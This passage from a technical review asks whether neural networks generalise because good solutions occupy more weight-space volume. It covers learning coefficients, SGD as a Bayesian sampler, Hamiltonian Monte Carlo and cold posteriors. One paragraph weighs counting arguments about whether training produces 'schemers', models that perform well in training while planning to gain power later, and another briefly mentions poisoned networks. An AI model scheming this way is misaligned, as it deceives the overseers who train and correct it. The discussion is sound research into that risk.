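where D is the number of training examples. For the main MNIST network, which had about 235,000 parameters, α was −0.18. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the largest radius by about a third, which implies a drop in volume of about 43,000 orders of magnitude.

| Dataset and network | Exponent α | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy with all the data |
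|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% |

The convolutional networks were more accurate, and their regions shrank more slowly as data was added. One interpretation is that a suitable architecture already favours solutions that remain valid with more data, so each new example rules out less of the surrounding region. But the exponent α also depends on how the regions are measured. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed α from −0.18 to −0.26 for the fully connected MNIST network.

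When the training set is fixed, solutions in larger regions tend to be more accurate. Training with smaller batches increased both volume and accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that searches for solutions whose neighbours also have low loss. These gains were modest compared with those from more data, and the relationship between volume and accuracy was noisy among networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

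The pattern was less consistent outside image classification. On modular arithmetic and a task with two interleaved spirals, training on less data sometimes found solutions with smaller regions than training on more data did. This could still fit the volume hypothesis if there were many such small regions, but the study didn't count them.

The modular arithmetic results are also evidence against a simple volume account of grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose sharply while the region around the network steadily shrank. The glass analogy predicts a drift towards solutions with more total volume. The results fit that prediction only if the late solutions make up for their smaller individual regions by being more numerous or by belonging to a larger connected region that straight-line measurements miss.

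### The learning coefficient

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes how quickly a low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold falls. This rate can affect the region's volume more than its curvature does.

Take two weights, each between −1 and 1, and two possible loss functions. Both have their minimum value of zero at the origin:

- L₁ = w₁² + w₂²
- L₂ = w₁² · w₂²

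The weight settings with L₁ below ε form a disc of area πε. The second loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its low-loss region is a cross that follows both axes. The area of this cross is

4√ε · [1 + ½ ln(1/ε)]

| Threshold ε | Area with L₁ below ε | Area with L₂ below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.22 |
| 10^−6 | 3.1 × 10^−6 | 0.032 |
| 10^−8 | 3.1 × 10^−8 | 0.0041 |

At a threshold of 10^−6, the cross is about 10,000 times larger than the disc. Each time the threshold falls by a factor of 100, the disc also shrinks by a factor of 100, but the cross shrinks by a factor of only about seven or eight.

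The general formula, given in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(k−1)

for small ε. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant and k is a whole number called the multiplicity. For the disc, λ is 1 and k is 1. For the cross, λ is ½ and k is 2, which accounts for the logarithm in its area. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the idea to the region around one particular solution of a deep network.

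The coefficient λ works like a weighted count of the directions that the data constrain. As Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a direction adds ½ if the loss rises as the square of the distance, ¼ if it rises as the fourth power, and nothing if moving along it has no effect on the loss. If the loss rises as the square of the distance in all d directions, λ is d/2, and redundant weights make it smaller.

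A smaller λ gives a solution an advantage that grows with the amount of data. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as the posterior giving more weight to the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. With m training examples, differences in average loss smaller than roughly 1/m barely affect the posterior, so the relevant volume is about c · m^(−λ), ignoring logarithms. If two solutions have λ = 10 and λ = 15 but the same c, the first has about 10^15 times the volume of the second at 1,000 examples.

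The constant c can reverse this order when data is limited. If the solution with λ = 15 has a c that is 10^20 times larger, it has more volume until there are about 10,000 examples. λ alone predicts which solution has more volume only in the limit of small thresholds, whereas a real training set corresponds to a particular threshold. A low λ therefore isn't enough to show that a solution takes up most of the volume.

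### Estimates in language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling weight settings near the trained ones. Suppose they draw settings with a probability proportional to exp(−β · loss), where a large β keeps the loss close to its minimum. The estimate is then

λ ≈ β · (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

In a bowl-shaped region, each constrained direction raises the average loss by 1/(2β), so it adds ½ to the estimate, as it should.

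Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and tested how much they could compress each model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with higher λ estimates were generally less compressible. For compression that stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

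This is evidence that the estimates track how precisely the weights must be set. Urdshals and colleagues use compression as an independent check because the true value of λ is unknown for large transformers. However, they compared models of different sizes and at different stages of training, not good and bad solutions to the same task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites evidence that the coefficient can distinguish networks trained in different ways even when their training losses are similar.

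The sampling may be unreliable at this scale. Ji and colleagues studied the 144 components of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, while it learned to match brackets. They found that standard sampling settings moved individual weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions. When they restricted the samples enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the prior. Standard sampling may therefore estimate λ for a much wider area than the region around the trained solution.

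Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples within an explicit region where the predictions stayed the same. Across 154 stages of training, changes in curvature correlated moderately with changes in how much each component affected the bracket predictions (median rank correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. The result connects local geometry to what a network computes, but Ji and colleagues didn't compare solutions that generalise with ones that don't.

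Sampling random directions can also give a misleading estimate of λ. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume around Pythia 31M fell roughly as ε^(n/2) when they lowered their threshold ε, as if the data constrained all n parameters. They suggest that their choice of divergence or prior may explain why this exponent is larger than usual estimates of λ. The sampling method may also contribute. If the divergence rises with the square of the distance in every sampled direction, each radius is proportional to √ε, so the estimated volume falls as ε^(n/2) even if there are flat directions that the sample missed.

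### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness applies to many of these volume estimates. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 78,400 weights into the hidden layer and 1,000 out of it, ignoring biases. Multiplying the incoming weights by 1.1 and dividing the outgoing weights by 1.1 has no effect on generalisation, but it can multiply the volume of the surrounding region by 1.1^77,400, or about 10^3,200. In orders of magnitude, that is almost a third of the difference Huang and colleagues reported.

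*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* includes an example in which rescaling does not cause this problem. The model multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Making one weight larger and the other smaller by the same factor leaves the measured area unchanged, because each layer has only one weight and so the stretching and shrinking cancel.

For larger networks, a common remedy is to make each random step proportional to the size of the weights it changes, so that two rescaled versions of a network give the same result. The main MNIST trends in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* appeared with and without this adjustment, but the exponent α changed from −0.18 to −0.09. The ranking of the regions by size is therefore more trustworthy than the reported size of the differences.

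Another answer, from Smith and Le, is that describing the same model in new units changes the prior's curvature along with the loss's, so the ratio in the Occam factor stays the same. This doesn't make two rescaled versions of a network equally probable under one fixed prior. The exact marginal likelihood avoids the problem because it includes all rescaled versions in a single total.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that the learning coefficient also stays the same under smooth, reversible changes of coordinates. Stretching one axis by a factor of ten multiplies the area of the disc by ten at every threshold, which changes c but not λ. But c can determine which solution has more volume at a realistic threshold, so comparing λ alone can give the wrong answer.

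### Bent regions and uncounted basins

Estimates based on straight lines include only the part of a region that a straight line from its centre can reach without leaving the region. In the cross-shaped example, a network at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0 can move along the horizontal arm without raising the loss. It could reach the vertical arm by turning at the origin, but a straight line there passes through weight settings with high loss. At a threshold of 10^−6, the estimate would therefore miss nearly all of the vertical arm.

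This error matters less if it is similar for good and bad solutions, but nobody has shown that it is. The gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude on SVHN doesn't settle the question, because estimates from random directions can be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude. The finding that poisoned networks have smaller regions is more reassuring, because it held after Scherlis and Belrose improved the sampling. However, their method also relies on straight lines, so it misses any volume that a straight line from the solution can't reach without leaving the region.

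The total volume of good or bad solutions depends on the number of basins as well as their sizes. Huang and colleagues had 531,000 extra SVHN images on which to make a network fail. Each image has nine wrong labels, so there are about 10^506,700 ways to get them all wrong and only one way to get them all right. Most of these wrong labellings may have far smaller regions than the one measured, and many could share a basin. But even if a good basin is 10^10,000 times larger than a bad one, good solutions don't necessarily take up more volume in total, because there are so many more ways to fail.

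Something similar happens in some simple networks. In *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021) describe earlier results showing that shallow networks have wide, flat minima, although other minima are exponentially more numerous. For each solution, they measured what share of the weight settings within a given distance fit the training data at least as well. Solutions with a larger share generalised better, and training methods designed to seek them improved the accuracy of standard image classifiers.

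If narrower solutions have more volume in total, Guess and Check would rarely find such wide regions, but a training algorithm that favours flatness could. Pakman and colleagues measured the density of states, which avoids the need to count basins. In their binary networks, the most common solutions were less accurate than those found by training.

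## Does gradient descent choose functions in proportion to their volume?

Volume can explain why trained networks generalise only if gradient descent tends to end at functions with large volumes. In the strictest version of this idea, the probability that training ends at a function equals the function's posterior probability. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this with training sets of up to 45,000 examples, far more than Guess and Check could handle. The two probabilities agreed closely for the functions that training finds most often, though not closely enough to predict test error precisely.

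### Counting where training runs end

Mingard and colleagues used tasks with two classes and identified each function by the labels it gives to a fixed test set, usually of 100 examples. For networks that fit all the training data, this leaves 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible functions.

To estimate how likely training was to produce each function, they drew random initial weights, trained the network until it first got every training example right, and recorded the labels it gave the test examples. They repeated this between 10^4 and 10^6 times for each experiment and counted how often each list of labels came up.

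They estimated the posterior using the Gaussian-process limit, in which the network is infinitely wide. With squared loss, which treats the two labels as the numbers −1 and +1, this limit gives an exact formula for the posterior. They drew samples of the network's outputs on the test examples from it, kept only the signs, and counted how often each function appeared. There is no exact formula with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, so they estimated the prior probability of the training labels alone, and of the training labels together with the function's test labels. They then divided the second by the first to get the function's posterior probability.

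| Task | Network | Training and test examples | Optimiser and loss | Average test error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd digit | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 and 100 | SGD, squared loss | 1.88% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two groups of clothing | Convolutional | 10,000 and 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.25% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | LSTM, a network that reads text in order | 45,000 and 50 | Adam, cross-entropy | 4.28% |
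| Radar signals from the ionosphere | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units | 301 and 50 | Adam, squared loss | 4.59% |

Agreement was closest in the MNIST experiment, which used a million training runs and a million posterior samples. For the most common functions, the probability under training and the posterior probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Both were far above the average probability over all 2^100 functions, which is about 10^−30. A few tens of functions held 90% of the probability under either method. The 913 functions that both methods found held 99.96% of the posterior probability and 97.70% of the probability under training.

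The functions that both methods found were also accurate, averaging fewer than two errors on the 100 test images. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible functions makes three or fewer. The correlation was also strong on Fashion-MNIST, and reasonable on the film reviews and radar signals. On MNIST, the correlation became much stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, which is consistent with Pakman and colleagues' finding that trained networks and random fits become more similar with more data.

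Changes to the architecture affected both probabilities in the same direction. When Mingard and colleagues gave the convolutional network max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area of the image, the network's error on Fashion-MNIST fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The best function found became more probable under both the posterior and training. We would expect this if the architecture improves generalisation by giving good functions more volume.

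### Why would training follow volume at all?

Gradient descent doesn't sample weights at random, so the agreement needs an explanation. Mingard and colleagues suggest that a function with a large volume usually has a large basin of attraction, so training reaches it from many starting points. The match between the two sizes need not be exact. Suppose training raises or lowers each function's probability by up to a factor of 100. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, training will still find it far more often, but if the volumes differ only tenfold, training could find the smaller one more often.

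They compare this with the evolution of RNA molecules. Many genetic sequences fold into the same shape, and evolution tends to first reach the shapes that the most sequences produce, even if it never has time to explore the others. The comparison is apt because most of their training runs stop as soon as the network fits the data.

The explanation predicts weaker agreement when the volumes are less uneven. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the MNIST training labels, which reduces the posterior's preference for accurate functions. On a test set of 50 images, the trained networks averaged 13.4% error, compared with 5.8% for posterior samples. The functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at one of them.

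This result supports the proposed mechanism, but it also shows that training does not always choose functions in proportion to their volume. When some of the labels were random, networks generalised much worse than they would have if training had chosen functions that way.

### Agreement on a logarithmic scale

A function's probability under training can be close to its posterior probability on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, and the two distributions can still imply quite different error rates. Suppose only two functions have appreciable probability, one with 1% test error and one with 4%. If the posterior gives them 80% and 20%, its expected error is 1.6%. If training finds each half the time, its expected error is 2.5%. Neither function's probability differs by more than a factor of 2.5, but the expected error is over 50% higher under training.

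Changing the training settings produced differences of this size. With Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%, and the probabilities of the most common functions then closely matched those for batches of 128. With squared loss, larger batches improved generalisation instead.

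Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. All four optimisers adjust the step size separately for each weight. Scherlis and Belrose argue that such optimisers should benefit less from volume, because they partly undo the uneven way in which the architecture maps weights to functions. Mingard's experiments don't show a clear penalty. With batches of 32, Adam had an error of 1.13% and plain SGD had 1.88%, though the two runs used different losses.

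Mingard and colleagues therefore separate why large networks generalise at all from how to make a working network better. They attribute the first mainly to volume and allow that the optimiser matters for the second. The distinction is reasonable for these tasks, where choosing randomly among all the functions that fit the training data would give 50% error and every trained network is below 5%. It is harder to defend when training sets are tiny. Peleg and Hein found that randomly sampled networks that fit such sets made more than four times as many errors as networks trained by SGD, so the optimiser's contribution there is too large to call fine-tuning.

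### How good is the estimate of the posterior?

The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, while the trained networks have hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units. Nobody can draw exact posterior samples from a finite network with 10,000 training images to check how much this matters. Mingard and colleagues reply that their layers are wide relative to the input and that earlier work found the approximation accurate for finite networks. But that work mostly concerned the prior, and a small error in the prior could grow once the data rule out nearly all of the prior's probability.

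The estimate for cross-entropy also relies on expectation propagation, an approximation that replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian. Agreement was looser with this loss, and Mingard and colleagues think the approximation may be responsible. But the two estimates also define fitting differently. The cross-entropy estimate counts any network that gets the training labels right, as Guess and Check does, while the squared-loss estimate gives more weight to networks whose outputs are close to −1 or +1, a stricter requirement. The closer agreement with squared loss may therefore depend partly on leaving out networks that only just fit.

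Small test sets are another weakness, since functions that agree on 100 images could differ on thousands of others. Larger test sets quickly become impractical, because if a function on 100 test images appears once in 1,000 runs, a comparable function on 200 images appears about once in a million. Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with other small test sets and again found close agreement. They also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so we can estimate a function's probability on a larger set by multiplying its probabilities on smaller ones.

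This independence makes the agreement less surprising than the huge number of functions suggests. Suppose a learner gets each of three hard images wrong half the time and each of the other 97 wrong 0.2% of the time. Then eight functions, one for each combination of answers on the hard images, have 82% of the probability. A second learner that gets the hard images wrong 60% of the time gives each of these eight functions a probability within a factor of two of the first learner's. Two learners can therefore agree on hundreds of functions because they tend to get the same few images wrong. The agreement is still evidence that the two methods generalise alike, but other accurate learners might also tend to get those images wrong, even if how they choose functions had nothing to do with volume.

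Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that two methods find the same functions. The neural tangent kernel approximates gradient descent by assuming an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69%, between the posterior's 1.61% and SGD's 1.88%, but it missed many fairly common functions. The functions it found in ten million samples accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior probability and 65.8% of the probability under SGD.

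Training runs can't test whether proportionality holds for rare functions, because even a million runs can't measure a probability of 10^−12, let alone 10^−100. Mingard and colleagues calculated posterior probabilities for functions with up to 100% test error and found that the probabilities fell roughly exponentially as the error rose, but they only conjecture that the same holds under training. This matters little for ordinary use, because the functions that both methods found hold nearly all the probability. However, the experiments confirm proportionality for only a tiny part of the range over which volumes vary.

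### When noisy gradient descent samples the posterior

One kind of gradient descent does sample the posterior exactly, at least in principle. Langevin dynamics adds fresh random noise to every weight at every step:

w ← w − η · ∇U(w) + √(2ηT) · z

Here η is the step size, z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian draws and T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. U is the training loss plus a penalty on the weights, and ∇U is its gradient. If the steps are very small and the process runs long enough, the probability density of finding it at w settles at

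p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T)

The gradient carries probability downhill at a rate of p · ∇U, and the noise spreads it from regions of high probability to regions of low probability at a rate of T · ∇p. The two flows cancel only when p is proportional to exp(−U/T).

This is a Bayesian posterior, with the likelihood given by the loss and the prior by the penalty. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives the correspondence for a two-layer network. With squared errors and weight decay of strength γ, the process samples the posterior for labels with noise variance T/2 and a Gaussian prior on the weights with variance T/γ, so stronger weight decay corresponds to a narrower prior.

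*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that the Langevin update, taken in finite steps without correcting for their size, is plain SGD with a different source of noise. Langevin noise is independent for each weight, whereas SGD noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch and has a structure that depends on the data.

The structure of the noise can change where the weights end up. In the earlier model with two weights, every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits the data. Langevin noise pushes the weights back and forth along this line, and with a Gaussian prior they end up spread along it as the posterior requires. SGD's gradients are all at right angles to the line, so SGD doesn't move the weights along it and stops once it gets there. More generally, when a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, the gradient of each example is zero and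 batch noise disappears, unless something else, such as weight decay, keeps the weights moving.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when SGD with a constant learning rate comes close to sampling a posterior anyway. They assume that the batch noise is Gaussian, that its size and shape stay constant, that the steps are small, and that the loss near the minimum is a bowl that curves upwards in every direction. The weights then bounce around the minimum with a Gaussian distribution. Along a single direction, its variance and that of the posterior are

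SGD: η · c / (2 · B · a)

posterior: 1 / (N · a)

where a is the curvature of the average loss, c is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, B is the batch size and N is the number of training examples. The two agree if η = 2B/(N · c). For 10,000 examples, batches of 32 and c = 1, this gives a learning rate of 0.0064.

With many weights, a single learning rate can satisfy this condition in every direction only if c is the same in all of them. If c is 100 times larger in one direction than in another, a learning rate that is right for the direction with the smaller c spreads the weights ten times too far along the other. Using separate step sizes for different directions can reduce the mismatch, and Mandt and colleagues derive the best ones. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the overall scale of the distribution but not its shape.

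The analysis covers one basin, so it can't explain why training leads to one function rather than another. Mandt and colleagues describe three phases: a search for a good region, a fairly direct path to the minimum, and random movement around it. Their assumptions often fail during the search, which is presumably when most of the selection among solutions happens. Contrary to the last assumption, large networks also have many directions in which the loss doesn't curve.

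Even true Langevin dynamics would take too long to sample basins in the right proportions. The time needed to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it, and Scherlis and Belrose call the running times required for real networks unrealistic. When Langevin noise is added to batch gradients, the batch noise in each step shrinks in proportion to the step size η, and the added noise only in proportion to √η. Small steps therefore let the added noise dominate, but they also slow exploration.

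Training without noise can also sample a posterior if the starting point is random. In the two-weight model, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. If both start as standard Gaussian draws, training ends at a random point on the line, with exactly the distribution that Guess and Check gives. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof by Matthews and colleagues that the same holds for linear regression in general. This result may describe their experiments better than Langevin dynamics does, because they stopped most runs long before noise could bring the weights to a stable distribution. But the proof assumes a linear model, and deep networks change their internal features as they train.

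### Networks that learn features

In the Gaussian-process limit, the kernel is fixed before any data arrive. Finite networks can learn features, which means their hidden units come to respond to patterns that matter for the task. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to the theory of feature learning, derives the Gaussian process as the limit of the posterior when there are few training examples. Feature learning helps explain why real networks perform better and need fewer examples than this limit predicts. Mingard's MNIST experiment had about ten training images per hidden-layer unit, so the finite network's posterior could differ from the one estimated in the experiment.

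*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) studies Bayesian networks with one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The hidden units learn features, but the predictions still follow a Gaussian process whose prior has only been rescaled. If the fit is exact, this rescaling changes the spread of individual draws but not the average prediction. Feature learning therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate Mingard's estimate, but the result is for a single hidden layer and may not hold for the convolutional networks or the LSTM.

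These theories apply to networks that have reached the steady state of Langevin training. They describe the posterior when networks learn features, but they don't show whether SGD samples from it.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) compares SGD with the Bayesian posterior on a small scale. The study trained many identical fully connected networks with SGD on a toy dataset of two interleaved half-moons, and used a Langevin method to approximate the local posterior. It then grouped the solutions into clusters and measured how much probability each method gave to each cluster. SGD gave more probability to one cluster than the posterior did. The two distributions agreed almost entirely only after the SGD distribution was tempered with a parameter of 0.5.

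Tempering usually means raising every probability to some power, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a power of ½, for example, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 67% and 33%. This keeps the clusters in the same order but changes how strongly the learner prefers the most probable ones. The study chose the parameter by comparing its theory with the observed SGD solutions, so the final agreement is weaker evidence than a match without adjustment. The agreement suggests that, on a problem far simpler than image classification, SGD's preferences are related to posterior volume but not proportional to it.

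### Counting possible models

Writers on deceptive AI have used the idea of SGD as a Bayesian sampler in arguments about which models training is likely to produce. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the concern that training could produce "schemers", models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument is that we should expect training to select a schemer because many different goals would motivate scheming and relatively few would make a model behave well for other reasons. On whether SGD favours simple models, Carlsmith cites Mingard's work but says he hasn't investigated the question in depth. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that networks can't generalise. In their example, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 problems, and almost every function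 that fits those problems fails on new ones. Trained networks do generalise, so SGD can't be choosing uniformly among the functions that fit. Mingard's results support this objection to counting functions. But simple functions correspond to more weight settings, so the results don't rule out an argument that counts weight settings instead, as some commenters on the essay propose. That argument would need evidence that schemers take up more volume than other models that perform equally well in training, and experiments on small two-class classifiers can't show whether they do.

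## What do Bayesian neural networks show about the posterior?

The experiments described so far either used small training sets or estimated the posterior from infinitely wide networks. Researchers who work on Bayesian neural networks have sampled the posterior of finite-width image classifiers given tens of thousands of training images. They usually report the accuracy of predictions averaged over many sampled networks, whereas the volume hypothesis is about one network drawn at random.

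### One network or the average of many

A Bayesian neural network draws S weight settings from the posterior and averages the probabilities they give to each label:

P(y | x, data) ≈ (1/S) · Σ P(y | x, wₛ)

This prediction is called the Bayesian model average. Guess and Check, by contrast, returns a single network.

Averaging can turn poor networks into a good predictor. Suppose there are ten classes, and each network drawn from the posterior independently has a 40% chance of labelling any given image correctly, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Out of 1,000 draws, about 400 pick the right class and about 67 pick each wrong one, so the most common label is almost always right. If every draw were wrong on the same 60% of images, taking the most common label would not help.

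A vote can be wrong about an image only if at least half of the draws are wrong about it, so the vote makes at most twice as many errors as the average draw. A poor vote is therefore evidence against the volume hypothesis. A good vote doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because a vote can be much more accurate than the average draw.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods walk through weight space in such a way that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes its walk from mechanics. As *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains, it treats the posterior as a landscape of potential energy,

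U(w) = −ln P(data | w) − ln P(w)

so that probable weight settings lie in valleys. The sampler gives a particle at the current weight setting a random push and lets it slide for a fixed time. It simulates the slide in small steps, each of which requires the gradient over the whole training set. It then accepts the new position with probability

min(1, e^(H_old − H_new))

where H is the potential energy plus the energy of motion. A perfect simulation would keep H constant and accept every move, so this test corrects for the errors that come from finite steps. Fresh pushes stop the particle from settling at the bottom of a valley.

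In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) applied HMC to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (a version with 100 classes), and to a film-review classifier with convolutional and LSTM layers. They trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips) because augmentation leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in the batch.

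For CIFAR10 they used 40,960 training images and a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. Each sample took 70,248 steps, or roughly an hour on a cluster of 512 specialised processors. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. In total, the chains took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for one SGD run.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR10 |
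|---|---|---|
| Average of HMC samples | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| One network trained by SGD | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Average of 50 networks trained by SGD (a deep ensemble) | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| Average of samples from Langevin dynamics with small batches | 89.32% | 78.80% |

On ordinary test images, the HMC average is 6.2 points more accurate than a single SGD network. Averaging 50 SGD networks gains five of those points, which leaves HMC 1.2 points ahead. HMC also has the best accuracy on CIFAR100 and the film reviews.

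### How good is one sample?

Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples perform worse than SGD solutions and do better only when averaged. This extends the results of Peleg and Hein, and of Pakman, to a training set about 70 times larger than Pakman's largest. The size of the gap depends on the task. With a small fully connected network on MNIST, HMC and SGD had very similar accuracy on ordinary test images.

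The sampled networks also make different predictions. For some CIFAR10 test images, the chain moved back and forth between networks that gave the true class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0. The average over the samples was well calibrated, meaning its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, even though many of the individual networks gave wrong answers with high confidence.

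Typical samples have a higher training loss than SGD solutions because a valley has much more volume slightly above its bottom than at the bottom. In a bowl-shaped valley, each direction that the data constrain adds about ½ to the total loss of a typical sample. If the data constrain 10,000 directions, the total loss is about 5,000 above the minimum, or 0.12 per image for 40,960 images. These samples come from the graded posterior, which allows some training error, so they aren't direct evidence about the networks that Guess and Check would accept.

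### Did the chains cover the posterior?

No test can prove that a chain has covered the posterior, because most of the probability could lie in a region the chain never reached. Izmailov and colleagues looked for signs of failure with a statistic called R̂, which compares the spread of samples pooled from several chains with the spread within each chain. A value near 1 means the samples within each chain are about as spread out as the pooled samples.

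R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities the networks predicted on the CIFAR10 test set and 98% on the film review test set. For individual weights, most R̂ values were small but some were very large, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

Reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so a chain could stay within one ordering and still reach every function. The agreement between the chains' predictions is therefore the more relevant evidence, and it is fairly good. One chain's average prediction gave the same class as the average of the other two on 94% of CIFAR10 test images.

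When the researchers plotted a flat slice through the samples from a single HMC chain, the samples appeared to lie in separate valleys. HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated valleys, so the valleys probably connect outside the slice. Measurements along straight lines from one solution would miss much of a region connected this way.

### Changing the prior over weights

The average's accuracy did not depend much on the prior over weights. Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of the Gaussian prior, using one chain of 40 samples for each value. A very small variance lowered accuracy, but a wide range of larger ones worked well, and every value they tried beat SGD. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a logistic prior, which gives large weights more probability.

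They conclude that the architecture matters more to the prior over functions than the distribution of the weights does. The experiment supports only half of this, since it varied the weights but not the architecture. The result also seems to conflict with Mingard's finding that larger weights greatly weaken a tanh network's bias towards simplicity. The ResNet's normalisation layers may explain the difference, since Teney and colleagues found that layer normalisation removes the effect of weight size on complexity. Averaging may also hide changes in the individual networks. Izmailov and colleagues similarly suggest that a large variance makes nearly every sampled network overconfident, but not their average.

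### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) had reached a much less favourable conclusion. The study used Langevin dynamics to sample weight settings w in proportion to exp(−U(w)/T), where U(w) is the energy, and varied the temperature T. At T = 1 this distribution is the posterior. Lowering T concentrates the probability on low-energy settings, and as T approaches 0 only the most probable ones remain. Setting T to 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and, for a Gaussian prior, dividing the prior's variance by ten.

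For a ResNet on CIFAR10, the average over samples at temperature T = 1 was less accurate than a single network trained by SGD, which reached 92.2% with data augmentation. Accuracy improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the average still beat SGD at T = 0.0001. For a text network on film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement below T = 1 is called the cold posterior effect.

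If the prior and the likelihood described the task correctly and the sampling were accurate, no other temperature could do better than T = 1 on average. Wenzel and colleagues considered whether the prior, the likelihood or the sampling was at fault, and suspected the prior. A faulty prior would be a serious problem for the volume hypothesis, because the architecture and the usual distribution of weights would then give too much posterior volume to networks that predict badly.

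They could not use full HMC on these networks, so they used a faster sampler that computes gradients from small batches. To check it, they generated data from the prior of some very small networks, so that T = 1 had to be the best temperature. T = 1 did come out best with both the fast sampler and HMC. Using more samples at T = 1 didn't help much, and they estimated that even an average over infinitely many networks at that temperature would do worse than an average at a temperature below 1.

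These checks don't entirely rule out the sampler as a cause. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code on the film reviews with its default settings, they got 85.5% at T = 1, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%. Their own HMC runs on that task were also most accurate at T = 1. However, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, point out that Adlam and colleagues had already found the effect in Gaussian-process regression, where an exact formula gives the posterior. The effect can therefore occur without poor sampling.

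### Data augmentation

On CIFAR10, data augmentation explains most of the disagreement. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code with and without it, using two types of normalisation.

| Normalisation | Data augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% |

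Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation and lowered it by two to three points without. The type of normalisation made no difference to this pattern.

Augmentation flips and shifts each image at random, so the network has to fit many versions of it, but the likelihood still counts the image only once. Izmailov and colleagues argue that the extra versions amount to extra data, which ought to narrow the posterior, as cooling does. Noci and colleagues suggest that augmentation expresses a belief that the label shouldn't change when an image shifts, and that this belief belongs in the prior. The effect would then still be partly a problem with the prior.

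### Curated labels

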